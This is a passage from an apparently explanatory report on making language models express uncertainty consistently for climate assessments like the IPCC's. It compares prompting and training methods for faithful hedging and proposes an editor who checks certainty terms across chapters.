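Getting checked answers takes the most work in this measure, since a team needs them in every field and again after every model update. If the team uses held-back studies or older findings instead, the correction may not suit projections for 2100.

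### Prompts and training

Lookup tables and corrections work on the model's output. Other researchers try to make the model hedge better in the first place. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had one language model write instructions for another, telling it to reflect on how sure it is and to put that into words. They then scored each answer for faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between how sure each claim sounds and the model's internal confidence in it

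A claim that sounds 90% certain when the model's internal confidence is 60% scores 0.7 for faithfulness. A separate model judged how sure each claim sounded, and its judgements correlated with people's at about 0.67. Across 14 models and 10 question sets, the prompt instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simpler prompt 83% of the time. The same instructions worked across subjects without adjustment, which is promising for an assessment that covers many fields.

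But higher faithfulness does not guarantee that a term means the same thing in every field. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 70%, and the model uses it when its internal confidence is 60% in physics and 80% in policy. Its faithfulness score is 0.9 in both fields, although the confidence behind "probably" differs by 20 percentage points.

Liu and Cohan, who worked on *MetaFaith*, later measured this shift by comparing a prompt of the same kind with their ordinary prompt, in which they only asked the model to hedge when its confidence was low.

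| Model | Error across sets, ordinary prompt | Error across sets, reflective prompt | Spread between hedges, ordinary prompt | Spread between hedges, reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The reflective prompt did not reduce the error across question sets for any of the four models, and it slightly increased the error for three. The hedges also became harder to tell apart, because the spread in internal confidence between them, relative to the average, fell in every model. A team that used such a prompt might get text that sounds suitably cautious while "probably" and "possibly" move closer together in meaning. The test covered only four models and most of the increases in error were small, so the evidence that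 the prompt does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to make hedges more consistent.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model on example answers with suitable hedges. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that it improved the calibration of hedges. A rival team, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), object in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that its simple sentence templates make the text repetitive and limit how well the method carries over to new tasks. They also criticise prompts like *MetaFaith*'s for making answers less accurate, although some of them helped to develop *MetaFaith*.

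Their own method trains the numbers first. The model answers each question several times and states its confidence in every sentence. A reward then favours answers in which that confidence is close to the internal confidence, with smaller rewards for being correct and for being well calibrated against the facts. The model also predicts what share of its sentences will match, and the researchers score that prediction:

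*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 90% and the actual share is 50%, *Z* is 0.84. For answers that match better than average, training multiplies the matching reward by 1 + *Z*, so the model learns most from good answers whose quality it judged correctly. This step improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers trained on a single dataset and tested on ten tasks from at least six subject areas. They report that the gains carried over to these tasks and that accuracy was maintained.

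A second model then replaces the numbers with hedges. The researchers wanted the wording to vary with the audience and type of text, and human judges strongly preferred the result. An assessment needs consistent wording instead, because a term that changes with the audience has no fixed meaning. Since the two stages are separate, a team could keep the trained model's numbers and use the IPCC's table to convert them to words, without retraining the model.

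Even then, the numbers would mainly reflect the model's internal confidence, which is high for any mistake it always repeats. This training also requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models do not release, so most assessment teams can only use prompting.

Whether a correction learned in one subject helps in another may depend on the subject it came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted a correction for hedged wording on each of three question sets and tested each correction on all three. On mixed exam questions, the correction fitted to those questions reduced the mismatch between wording and confidence by 0.11 on average, while the one fitted to a reading test reduced it by 0.36. Results varied widely between models, but they suggest that a correction fitted to a team's own field may not be the best one.

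### An editor across chapters

All of these measures can fail unnoticed if nobody compares the chapters. Some IPCC authors Janzwood interviewed wanted somebody to do that. The IPCC workshop paper lists the people who work on a report, and several nearly fill this role. Chapter scientists check text and references, but each works for one chapter, and the IPCC's formal procedures do not mention them. Review editors make sure that authors respond to comments on their chapter. Co-chairs oversee a whole working group but, according to Janzwood's interviewees, are too busy to check its terms.

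An editor for certainty terms would read across chapters and working groups. Software can list every defined term, flag a "likely" that lacks italics, and show where a summary uses a different term from the chapter it summarizes. The editor would then read the evidence behind findings from different fields that use the same term. If "high confidence" rests on thirty studies in one chapter and three in another, the editor would ask both teams to explain. The chapter authors should keep the final decision, because they know the literature and because three excellent studies can outweigh thirty poor ones.

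Checking every finding would take too long. By Scartozzi's count, Working Group II's latest report has about 6,100 rated findings. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than 1,000 hours, while checking a random sample of 20 from each of 18 chapters would take 60. The sample should include findings that a model helped to draft, and the editor should not rely on the same model to judge them, since it may have the same bias that produced the wording.

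No experiment has compared reports with and without such an editor, so the case for one rests on the authors' accounts of how little checking happens now. Having two editors, one from the physical sciences and one from the social sciences, would limit the influence of either discipline's idea of strong evidence.

The best time for the main check is after the expert review of the first draft, when authors still have two meetings ahead and have not yet written the summary for policymakers. The editor should check the summary once it is drafted, because authors merge findings there. The editor should do a last check after the governments' approval session, because "trickle-back" can carry a term changed in the plenary into a chapter whose evidence has not changed.
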